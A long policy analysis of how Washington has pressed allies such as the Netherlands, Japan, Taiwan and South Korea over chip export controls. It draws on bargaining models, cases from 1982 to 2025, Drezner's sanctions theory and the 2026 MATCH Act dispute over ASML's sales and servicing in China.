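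**Private information.** Each side knows more about its own stocks and politics than about the other's. Suppose Washington believes the ally would lose 80 in a breakdown, so it makes a final demand for 60. The ally has secretly stocked up on spare parts and would lose only 50. It refuses, and the two sides lose a combined 80, although many deals would have suited both. The ally could tell Washington about the spare parts, but Washington would expect it to claim to have them even if it didn't.

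Winning one dispute can weaken Washington in the next. Suppose it wins its 10, and the alarmed ally then develops enough alternatives to cut its own loss from 50 to 25. At the next negotiation the formula gives −2.5, so the United States has to make a small concession.

### The formal theory of coercion

Economists have built much more detailed models of this last effect. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant country, the "hegemon", threatens to cut foreign firms off from something it supplies. Nobody haggles. The hegemon makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the firm accepts if

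V − T ≥ V°,

where V is the value of the firm with access, T is the cost of the demand and V° is the firm's value without access. The hegemon therefore asks for V − V°, the whole of what the firm would lose.

With the numbers above, the ally would concede 50 if the United States could make the final offer, and the United States would concede 30 if the ally could. Nash's answer is halfway between, with the ally conceding 10. So people who think Washington would win and people who expect a compromise may agree about the losses and disagree about whether Washington can convince its ally that an offer is final.

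In the paper, the hegemon's threats are believable because each target is tiny. According to a footnote, the hegemon loses nothing by excluding one such firm, since the rest of the world economy carries on as before. That is reasonable for one bank among thousands but plainly false for TSMC or SK Hynix.

The allies are also part of the power that the paper measures. Its estimates for the "American Coalition" include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the euro area, on the assumption that they join in American threats. The coalition often supplies more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's financial services. If Washington fell out with its allies over AI, it might lose both their chips and their help against China and Russia.

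On the other hand, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's earlier *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023) gives a reason to think A is larger than the chip trade alone would suggest. In that model, the hegemon gets its power by coordinating threats across many relationships. Washington can threaten to cut off an ally's software, machines, models and military protection all at once, and the ally may be able to do without any one of them but not all four.

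### Why the last few percent matter most

Clayton and colleagues also show that power rises much faster than market share as a supplier approaches complete control. Their full formula has many terms, but in a sector where a country imports everything it needs, power is proportional to −log(1 − s), where s is the share that the hegemon controls. Setting the power from controlling half of supply at 1 gives these values:

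| Share controlled | Power |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 85% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 4.3 |
| 99% | 6.6 |

Raising control of the supply from 85 to 95 percent adds about five times as much power as raising it from 50 to 60 percent, because it cuts the supply the target can fall back on from 15 percent to 5 percent.

For chips, this favours the Netherlands in EUV lithography, where ASML makes every machine and the formula sets no upper limit. American power over design software is harder to judge because estimates of the main suppliers' combined share differ by about ten percentage points, a difference that matters a lot on this part of the curve.

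The formula also implies that allies gain most from acting together when they are rival suppliers. Two rivals with 45 percent each would have a power of about 0.9 apiece if they acted alone, but 3.3 if they withheld supplies together. South Korea, with two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, is in roughly this position if it can direct both companies. Adding Dutch lithography to a Korean memory embargo would do less at first, because the lack of memory would already have stopped production of the new processors. It would mainly make it harder for Micron to expand.

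These figures indicate the shape of the relationship but not its size. They come from applying a formula to broad sectors such as finance and manufacturing, and they assume that buyers have time to rearrange all their purchases. But a chip factory can't replace a tenth of its inspection software with a rival's and keep running. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) instead holds prices fixed and traces each producer's dependence on particular sellers through the whole trade network, which may better describe the first months of a cut-off.

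### Why a hegemon might limit itself

A country that overuses its power can lose much of it to a fairly small rival. After the 2014 invasion of Crimea, Russia expanded its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. According to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They think an alternative supplier with even 10 percent of the market can protect a medium-sized economy from much of a hegemon's coercion.

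Governments can anticipate the coercion and prepare for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that access to the hegemon's system is worth 100 to a country and its own alternative is worth 50. The hegemon will demand 50, leaving the country with 50. But the alternative improves with use and would be worth 60 if the country relied on it completely. So the country leaves and gets 60, and the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon had bound itself never to take more than 30, the country would have stayed and kept 70, and both would have been better off.

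In the paper's basic model, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon in this way. Clayton and colleagues call this result extreme, and their general model predicts only a tendency toward it. They conclude that a hegemon can gain by limiting its own demands, for example by submitting to the rules of an international organisation.

That would be sensible advice for Washington, but it is hard to follow. An ally has to believe the limit will last, and Washington can easily withdraw much of what allies have now, such as the Dutch and Japanese licence exemptions. An ally that expects a new demand every year has good reason to pay for alternatives, even if no single demand is large.

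There is some evidence that pressure works and that its targets then try to escape it. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. Western companies mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese companies responded to the chip controls by doing more research at home. The Chinese companies' response doesn't show that allied firms would do the same, and allied firms would probably find it harder to justify the cost while American suppliers still served them well.

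### Shared losses and unequal losses

The obvious objection is that a breakdown can hurt both sides but hurt one far more. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point in 1945 about Nazi Germany's trade with its neighbours. The trade benefited everyone involved, but unequally, and Germany had arranged it to maximise its leverage over them. In the bargaining model, too, the ally's concession depends on the difference between the two sides' losses. Washington could therefore have the stronger hand even though it would also suffer from a breakdown.

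Smaller threats also work well for Washington in the model. Suppose that withholding design software from an ally's own AI chip company would cause a loss of 2 for the United States and 20 for the ally. The formula then gives a concession of 9, nearly as much as the 10 from a total cut-off, with about a quarter of the damage if talks fail.

But the ally can choose its threats too. If it slowed deliveries until the American loss also reached 20, the concession would fall to zero. Washington might then add another restriction, and the ally another delay. Each step would bring them closer to a total breakdown that neither government had decided on, and neither would know exactly how much the other could take.

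This reply is fairly convincing against the idea that Washington can get whatever it wants from small threats, but less so when the demand is small. An ally might accept a loss of 5 or 10 on its exports to China without compensation, because under the formula it would concede that much anyway. Giving up frontier AI, a loss of 40, is well beyond that, so unequal losses would only reduce the compensation Washington has to offer. But if the ally believes that Washington's offer is final, it would give up its AI for nothing, because losing 40 is better than losing 50.

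## What happened when Washington pressed its allies, 1982 to 2025

American export law acts on companies, whereas bargaining models treat an ally as a single player that weighs its losses and decides. When Washington gives an allied company an order, the company's own government can let it obey, tell it to defy the order, or adopt the American policy as its own. Allied governments told their companies to defy Washington in only one of seven disputes between 1982 and 2025, the oldest.

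### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s, several Western European countries planned to import Siberian gas through a new 3,000-mile pipeline. French, West German, Italian and British companies had contracts for the compressors that would push the gas along, and all of them relied on turbine parts patented by the American company General Electric. The Reagan administration feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas and that Moscow would spend the income on Western technology.

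After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric lost $175 million in exports of rotors and other parts, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold 1982), a briefing for Congress. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence from General Electric to make the rotors itself. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences. Like the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the order applied to goods made abroad with American technology.

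European companies at first moved to obey, according to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019). But on 22 July France told its companies to honour their contracts. Britain gave four companies the same order in early August, under a 1980 law that Parliament had passed to resist American claims of this kind. Dresser Industries, of Dallas, had told its French subsidiary to stop work, so the French government used a 1959 law to requisition the subsidiary's services. The West German and Italian governments said their companies would keep their contracts too.

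In late August a freighter left Le Havre for the Soviet Union with three compressors. Washington barred Dresser France and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Within days, four senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalty, and the administration reduced it to a ban on American oil and gas equipment. British, Italian and West German companies faced only this narrower ban when they shipped their own machines.

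Reagan dropped the sanctions on 13 November. He spoke of an understanding with the allies, but the British and French foreign ministers said Washington had made the decision alone. Over the next six months, European companies signed another $1.5 billion of contracts with the Soviet Union.

Nephew thinks Washington lost partly because it wouldn't bear any of the cost. It refused to stop American grain sales to the Soviet Union. It asked Japan to keep Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to Moscow, and ten days after the prime minister agreed, it licensed Komatsu's American rival, Caterpillar, to make the same kind of sale. Japan later let Komatsu go ahead. The penalties also hurt American suppliers, and members of Congress began work on a bill to cancel them. Each European government that defied Washington made it easier for the next one to do so.

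The case shows that an allied government can make a company defy Washington when the company would rather comply. It is weaker evidence about chips, because a chip factory would need American parts within months. John Brown Engineering, the main British supplier, could survive for a while without American oil and gas technology, and the Soviet Union was already building its own turbines. The French government could requisition a finished compressor, but the Dutch and South Korean governments can't requisition the spare parts their chipmakers would need from California.

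### The EUV licence, 2019

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV lithography machine from ASML. The Dutch government had approved the export, and American officials spent months trying to change its mind. They looked into blocking the sale themselves but reportedly found that the machine's American content fell below the 25 percent de minimis threshold.

So American officials had to persuade the Dutch. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they reportedly handed over an intelligence assessment of what China might do with ASML's machine. There was also a quiet threat: Charles Kupperman, then deputy national security adviser, later recalled reminding Dutch diplomats that ASML's machines don't work without American parts, which the White House could restrict.

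ASML's export licence had run out that summer. The Dutch government didn't renew it, but never announced a refusal. For years ASML said that it was waiting for a licence. The company couldn't have defied Washington, because it needed Dutch permission for the export.

Washington got all it asked for, and the Dutch gave up little. ASML lost one order and the prospect of more in China, while its other customers wanted more EUV machines than it could build. The Dutch also had security reasons of their own to hesitate over the export, since EUV machines were already on the multilateral control list. Nobody outside the talks can say how much the remark about American parts influenced the Dutch.

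### TSMC and Huawei, 2020

Huawei was one of TSMC's two largest customers in 2019, accounting for about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue. After BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in May 2020, TSMC took no new orders from the company, and it stopped shipping to Huawei when the grace period ended in mid-September.

TSMC made this decision without instruction from Taiwan's government, which neither formally objected nor adopted the same control. The government added Huawei to its own list of restricted companies only in June 2025, five years later.

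TSMC lost little by complying, because other customers quickly took the capacity that Huawei had used. Its revenue rose by about a quarter in 2020. If it had defied Washington, it could have lost the machines, parts and software it needed to make chips for all its other customers. No government was telling it to keep supplying Huawei, either. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if Taipei ordered it to keep supplying a customer.

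Compliance also had gaps. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made, apparently for a different Chinese customer. TSMC stopped supplying that customer and informed the American government. Huawei got chips even though TSMC seems to have followed the policy.

### The October 2022 rules and the Dutch and Japanese controls

The October 2022 rules kept American machines and engineers out of advanced Chinese chip plants unless BIS granted a licence. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop servicing customers in China, although the Dutch government had adopted no such restriction.

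Washington also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from filling the gap that American toolmakers had left. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and Dutch controls on the more advanced immersion DUV machines followed in September. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

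China used the delay to buy lithography machines. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, the average price of the lithography machines China imported rose by more than 200 percent between early 2022 and early 2024, while the worldwide average price of ASML's non-EUV machines rose by about 20 percent. Inflation can't explain that difference, so Chinese factories must have been buying much more advanced models. China provided nearly half of ASML's revenue in the second quarter of 2024, compared with 15 to 20 percent in the past, according to CEPA.

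The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to much of what Washington wanted, while their companies had some of their best years in China. The companies sold only what their governments still allowed, and ASML had licences to ship some restricted models until the end of 2023. The Dutch government partly revoked those licences shortly before they expired, reportedly after American officials complained.

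Washington then sought more restrictions, and in October 2023 BIS applied its zero threshold for American content to some of ASML's older immersion machines. Rhodium Group says BIS did this to force the Dutch to extend their own controls, which they did in September 2024. The Dutch government thus accepted tighter limits on what ASML could sell, but regained the authority to decide on those sales.

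### The threat of July 2024

By mid-2024, American officials were complaining that ASML and Tokyo Electron still sold and serviced older machines that Chinese companies used to make fairly advanced chips. The officials reportedly told the Dutch and Japanese governments that Washington might apply the foreign direct product rule to the two companies unless those governments tightened their controls.

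The allies resisted more openly than before. Unnamed Japanese officials said they wouldn't comply, which CEPA calls unprecedented. The Netherlands could have asked the EU to retaliate under its new law against economic pressure, but didn't. The threat alone sent Tokyo Electron's shares down 7.5 percent and ASML's down 11 percent, which took $46.7 billion off ASML's market value. The shares recovered when reports appeared that Washington would exempt allied toolmakers.

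Washington retreated over the summer, but its December 2024 rules made the Dutch and Japanese exemptions depend partly on those countries having equivalent controls of their own. Rhodium Group predicted that both governments would quietly tighten their rules, especially on repairs and spare parts, to keep the exemptions. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced new controls on some measuring and inspection equipment. Germany, which had resisted joining the controls, also got an exemption, but Rhodium warned that Washington could withdraw it.

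South Korea got no such exemption, although officials had suggested in the summer that it would. Rhodium Group says Seoul could regain "licensing sovereignty" by adopting equivalent controls. The term also fits the Dutch and Japanese cases. An allied government can issue its own licences as long as it refuses roughly the exports Washington would have refused.

### Korean memory plants in China, 2025

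Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory in China. Those plants need American machines and parts, so the October 2022 rules could have slowly shut them down. BIS exempted both companies for a year, then in October 2023 gave them standing permission to receive most American equipment without separate licences.

On 29 August 2025, four days after South Korea's president visited the White House, BIS announced that it would withdraw the permissions at the end of the year. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade their technology. BIS estimated that the change would add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

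The Korean government negotiated and the companies prepared to apply for licences. Neither publicly threatened to withhold high-bandwidth memory from American buyers. In December, BIS reportedly approved a year's supply of equipment for each company, so the plants could operate through 2026 without a separate application for every shipment.

Washington dropped the most burdensome version of its plan, and the companies gave up an open-ended permission for one that BIS has to renew each year. The plants kept running, so the harm has mostly been uncertainty. Washington can make new demands at each December renewal, which may be worth more to it than a single concession would have been.

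This was input denial, because BIS was controlling American exports to plants in China. The chipmakers never had to choose between obeying Washington and obeying Seoul. Seoul could order SK Hynix to keep its factory in Wuxi open, but it couldn't order Applied Materials or Lam Research to send the parts.

### Nexperia, 2025

The Nexperia affair was about who ran a Dutch chipmaker. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes very large numbers of basic chips for cars and other products. Its biggest factory is in Hamburg, and it does much of its assembly in China. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024.

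Nexperia's European managers had been talking to the Dutch economics ministry since 2023 about making the company less dependent on China. Their plans included an independent supervisory board and a Western shareholder. Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech and Nexperia's chief executive, rejected the plans.

The evidence of American pressure comes from court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The papers quote the minutes of a meeting on 12 June 2025, where officials from the US bureau of international security and nonproliferation told Dutch officials that Zhang's position was a problem and that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". Nexperia risked losing access to the American market if Zhang stayed.

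On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took powers over Nexperia under a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The timing suggests a link to the Affiliates Rule. The ministry acted one day after it became clear that the rule would extend Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia, as van Gerven (2025) points out in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*.

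Karremans gave parliament a different explanation in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that the executive owned. For up to a year, the order let the minister block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production or know-how. Karremans wrote that no other country had given instructions or been consulted about the order.

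Nexperia's own managers brought a separate case to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang in October and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The judges had evidence of a serious conflict of interest. Zhang had told Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another company Zhang owned, when Nexperia needed only about a third of them.

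These papers show that Washington told the Dutch government what it wanted, and that the Dutch knew how Nexperia might be harmed if they refused, but not that they acted for that reason. The minister and the judges had substantial reasons of their own, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says the minister's order played no role in the court's ruling. American pressure probably affected the timing. It may also have caused part of the trouble inside the company, since the court found signs that the coming sanctions had led Zhang to change Nexperia's strategy without consulting colleagues.

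China responded to the intervention by stopping Nexperia's Chinese sites from exporting, and carmakers had to look for other suppliers of the cheap chips that run headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had begun to let chips through again, and called the suspension a constructive step (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule earlier that month. Wingtech is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands in arbitration (Techzine, *Nexperia live blog*).

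Washington still got the change of management it had asked for. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia is now also suing Zhang. Later in November, the officials the court had put in charge began looking for investors.

After the court's first measures, the company's Chinese divisions broke with its European and Southeast Asian ones, and the production chain connecting them largely stopped working. When governments disagree, each part of a multinational may follow the government it operates under. That would be awkward for the Netherlands in a dispute with Washington, because ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego.

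### Comparing the cases

| Case | What Washington wanted | Threat | Companies | Home governments | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | No compressors for the pipeline | Loss of American supplies | Began to obey, then shipped | Ordered or backed delivery | Washington, fully |
| EUV licence, 2019 | No EUV machine for SMIC | Loss of American parts, hinted at | ASML waited for a licence | Let the licence lapse | The Netherlands, fully |
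| Huawei, 2020 | No chips for Huawei | Penalties under the FDPR | TSMC stopped supply | Taiwan stayed out of it | TSMC, fully |
| Equipment controls, 2022–23 | Dutch and Japanese controls like the American ones | Wider American jurisdiction | Sold what was still legal | Adopted controls months later | The Netherlands and Japan, partly |
| FDPR threat, 2024 | Fewer sales and less servicing of older machines | FDPR on allied toolmakers | Sold what was still legal | Objected; the Dutch later added controls | Both sides, partly |
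| Korean plants, 2025 | No expansion or upgrades in China | Separate licences for American equipment | Prepared to apply for licences | Negotiated | Both sides, partly |
| Nexperia, 2025 | A new chief executive | Loss of American trade | Split | The Dutch intervened, for other stated reasons | Unclear |

Companies have obeyed American rules quickly whenever the rules applied to them and their own government was silent. Even in 1982, they complied at first. Nephew quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's explanation that companies are usually easier to coerce than states because chief executives care about profits, not political reputation. No allied government has ordered a chipmaker to defy Washington, so nobody knows what ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix would do if given contradictory orders.

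Governments have agreed more slowly and less fully. The full concessions of 2019 and 2020 each concerned a single Chinese customer. When Washington wanted a lasting policy towards a whole market, it got narrower controls, later than it wanted, and had to ask for more. Dutch officials in particular seem to have cared a good deal about issuing the licences themselves, and they have given up sales to keep that power.

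The costs were also uneven. ASML and TSMC gave up sales to China, but other customers were waiting for their products. The Nexperia affair hurt the Dutch far more, mostly through Chinese retaliation.

### Why threats against allies can work

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that allies concede more under economic sanctions than adversaries do. A government that gives in to a threat loses whatever it concedes, and it may also weaken its position in the next dispute. An adversary expects many more disputes, so it will suffer a good deal before it gives in, while an ally expects few and mostly compares what it would lose immediately by conceding with what it would lose immediately by refusing.

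The same expectation makes Washington slower to threaten an ally, because it too has less to gain from a reputation for toughness. It will do so only when a breakdown would cost the ally much more than it would cost the United States. Drezner's predictions are as follows:

| | Few future conflicts expected (allies) | Many future conflicts expected (adversaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more | Large concessions | Moderate concessions |
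| Target would lose only slightly more | No threat | Small concessions |

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, opens with the examples of Iraq and Israel. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, but it gave up no territory until an army forced it out. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused to stop building and lost the next election partly for that reason, and its successor agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlements. Drezner tested the theory statistically and found strong support for it.

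The chip cases fit Drezner's theory reasonably well. In 2019 and 2020, ASML or TSMC would have lost far more from a refusal than the United States, relations were good, and Washington got what it wanted. In 1982 the two sides' losses would have been similar. The theory implies that Washington shouldn't have made that threat, and its retreat suggests that it had misjudged the losses. But there are only seven cases, and it is easy to decide afterwards that the losses must have been unequal wherever a threat worked.

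Some successes may also have gone unreported. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a government that prefers conceding to being sanctioned will concede as soon as it believes the threat. Most successful coercion should therefore end before anyone imposes a sanction, and people who study only imposed sanctions will underestimate how often coercion works. Drezner found strong statistical support for this in disputes over economic and regulatory goals, though security disputes may differ. In the EUV case, the public learned of the pressure only because officials talked to reporters, since Washington had imposed no sanctions and the Dutch government had made no announcement.

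Failures can stay hidden too. If an American official privately asked an ally to stop something and dropped the matter after a refusal, neither side would have much reason to publicise it. The known cases could therefore make American pressure look weaker or stronger than it is.

These cases are also limited as precedents because none involved a demand about an ally's own AI. Five of the seven concerned business with China, the pipeline concerned business with the Soviet Union, and Nexperia had a Chinese owner. Allied governments shared some of Washington's worries about China, which made it easier for them to agree.

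Drezner's theory gives a reason to expect more resistance if Washington asked an ally to give up frontier AI. Withholding an EUV machine from SMIC did not weaken the Netherlands in later talks. But an ally without frontier AI would depend more on American models in every later dispute, and it would have to consider that before agreeing. If it already expected more quarrels with Washington, it would behave more like an adversary in Drezner's model and concede less.

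Another of Drezner's cases comes closer to such a demand. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up a nuclear weapons programme, and in 1976 Seoul cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. That was a large concession by an ally over its own technology. But South Korea relied on American troops and loans, and it supplied nothing that the American nuclear programme needed. Today it supplies memory chips that American AI companies need, though it still relies on American troops.

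## The 2026 dispute over the MATCH Act

Presidents and their officials ran the American side of all seven earlier disputes, so they could soften a demand or drop it when an ally resisted. The MATCH Act would leave them much less room to do so, because it sets a deadline for allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines. Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December 2026, and the Dutch government was trying to stop it.

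### How the bill works

The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, officials list the machines that no adversary can make in quantity to a comparable standard, and the factories to cut off, mainly Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
2. Meanwhile they negotiate with every friendly country that makes such machines. They ask each one to ban sales of the machines to China and a few other adversaries, and to refuse licences for selling or servicing almost any equipment at the listed factories.
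3. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that all these countries have complied or name the ones that haven't. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.
4. The US government then has to impose the controls on exports from the countries it named.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the full extension.

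The list of machines must include every immersion DUV machine, however imprecise. ASML can currently sell some of these to China with a Dutch government licence. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt.

Washington could impose the controls in two ways, or both at once. It could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, much as the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) already does, and end the exemptions for Dutch and Japanese exporters. Or it could restrict what allied companies do with essential American components. For example, BIS might allow the export of a light source from San Diego only on condition that ASML doesn't put it in a machine for a Chinese customer. The second route is a conditional form of input denial, so it would be harder to challenge in law, but it works only for parts that the toolmaker can't get elsewhere.

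The bill also covers any foreign machine with "more than zero percent" controlled American content, which would include the $80 million lithography machine in the earlier example, at 12 percent. This provision changes less than it seems to, because BIS already presumes that practically every such machine meets the FDPR's technology test. It would mainly stop toolmakers from escaping American law by using fewer American parts.

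The bill would also give officials less room to make exceptions. BIS now decides whether to license sales to particular Chinese companies and assesses their affiliates case by case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill would cover new subsidiaries and joint ventures automatically. It would also leave the president with less to offer Beijing in negotiations, where Washington has previously suspended the Affiliates Rule as a concession.

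### Three versions and a compromise

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* on 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026). In June, Representative Baumgartner proposed a milder version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
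|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Certification | All allies together | Each ally separately | All allies together |
| Licences for sales | Refused | Refused | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing at listed factories | Refused | Refused | Licence needed |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

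Certification could matter a good deal to the allies' bargaining position. The Senate bill would make the allies easier to split, because Japan could satisfy Washington and leave the Netherlands to face the controls alone. The House bill would give them a reason to press any ally that refuses, because one country's refusal would trigger a servicing ban that isn't limited to that country's companies. Officials could lift the ban for an ally that had complied, but they wouldn't have to.

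The Senate bill also sets more conditions for acting against an ally. Officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine American security. The bill describes an agreement reached partly through "positive incentives" as the most sustainable way to align controls. But it drops the word "controlled" from the content test, so on a literal reading any American part would count.

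Both April bills define the listed factories very broadly, including plants whose owner has a joint research agreement with Huawei. That clause is not limited to plants in China, so read literally, it could cut off a European chip factory. The June amendment omits the clause, but it lists removing allied countries' licence exemptions as one way to impose the controls. It would also require BIS to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers about the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

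Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a July 2026 news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the MATCH Act would be in the package of changes senior senators had agreed for the Senate's defence bill. It added that the administration had not yet taken a public position.

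Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators had kept the 150-day deadline but softened the rule on servicing. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the April bills would have banned such servicing.

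Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and needed amending. If Congress couldn't amend it in time, the act might be left out of the defence bill and postponed until the new year. Gallego still expected enough political support for continued limits on China's access to chip technology, so a delay wouldn't necessarily end the dispute.

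### Fairness and servicing

The sponsors argue that American toolmakers carry more of the burden than their foreign competitors. Senator Pete Ricketts, the main Senate sponsor, says in a statement from Representative Michael Baumgartner's office that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". The June amendment responds to this complaint: it would bar Washington from extending the deadline in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

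The complaint that stricter US controls put American toolmakers at a disadvantage is reasonable where they compete with foreign companies. If Lam Research can't sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron can, Lam loses the sale and China gets a machine anyway. The complaint applies poorly to ASML, because no American company makes immersion lithography machines. Washington could also put the companies on equal terms by loosening its own controls, so the case for the bill depends mostly on security.

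The sponsors mainly argue that companies can evade controls that target them by name. A front company can buy a machine for a named company. A named company can also buy equipment for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one. Lawmakers hope to stop such transfers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. A nationwide ban would be simpler to enforce because the seller wouldn't have to work out who would really use the machine.

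The bill's servicing provisions are probably its most consequential part, because Chinese factories stocked up on machines while Washington and its allies negotiated, and a ban on new sales would not affect those machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts in the article suggest that without this help all of China's advanced tools would stop working within a year.

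That forecast is untested. When ASML's American employees stopped serving Chinese customers in 2022, engineers of other nationalities could continue the work. Chinese factories have also had four years to stockpile parts and train their own staff, and they could strip some machines to repair others. But the bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training, so a factory under a full ban would lose much more than visits from engineers.

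The December compromise would cost ASML less than a ban if BIS granted licences freely. But it would let Washington decide which Chinese factories a Dutch company may serve, a power the Dutch government gave up sales to keep in 2023 and 2024. BIS could also approve servicing for a few months at a time and ask for something at each renewal, as it can now with its yearly approvals for the Korean memory plants.

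### Sovereignty and Chinese substitutes

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. It cited its sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government says the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell to China. That position doesn't commit it to allowing more sales, since the Dutch have tightened their own controls several times and could do so again while still objecting to an American deadline.

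Critics also expect the bill to help Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to buy a worse Chinese machine, and a toolmaker can't easily improve its machines until customers use them in production. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers those customers. It would also remove any doubt among Chinese officials about whether to keep paying for alternatives.

The sponsors can answer that the act would also cut off Chinese toolmakers' factories, including from foreign parts. That could slow the toolmakers considerably, at least on components they can't yet make. But both April bills keep immersion machines on the list even if China learns to build its own, so ASML might lose the Chinese market to a local rival and still have no right to compete for it. The House bill's five-year expiry limits this risk, but the Senate bill has no expiry.

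### What ASML could lose

Customers in China accounted for about 30 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. That is nearly €10 billion. ASML has told investors to expect that share to be about 20 percent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The actual loss would probably be smaller. Foreign-owned plants in China could keep buying, and ASML might still sell older, non-immersion machines to Chinese factories that aren't on the list. But ASML couldn't replace the lost sales as easily as it replaced SMIC's single EUV order in 2019, because having customers waiting for EUV machines doesn't give it more buyers for immersion ones.

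If ASML defied Washington, it would risk the other 80 percent of its revenue, because the machines behind it depend on American parts too. ASML therefore has good reason to lobby against the bill, but almost no reason to violate it if it becomes law.

### The allies respond

The Dutch government has argued its case in letters to parliament and directly to Washington. Prime Minister Rob Jetten appealed to Congress, and he and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to get the bill scrapped. On 26 November Sjoerdsma raised the possibility of countermeasures. He planned talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December.

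Allies rarely aim so much of this effort at Congress, but if the bill passes, officials won't be able to drop the threat as they did in 2024.

The European Commission has taken a similar line. In early December the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another. The Commission can't issue ASML's licences, but trade retaliation is an EU power. France would probably support a firm response, given that President Macron visited ASML with Jetten in September.

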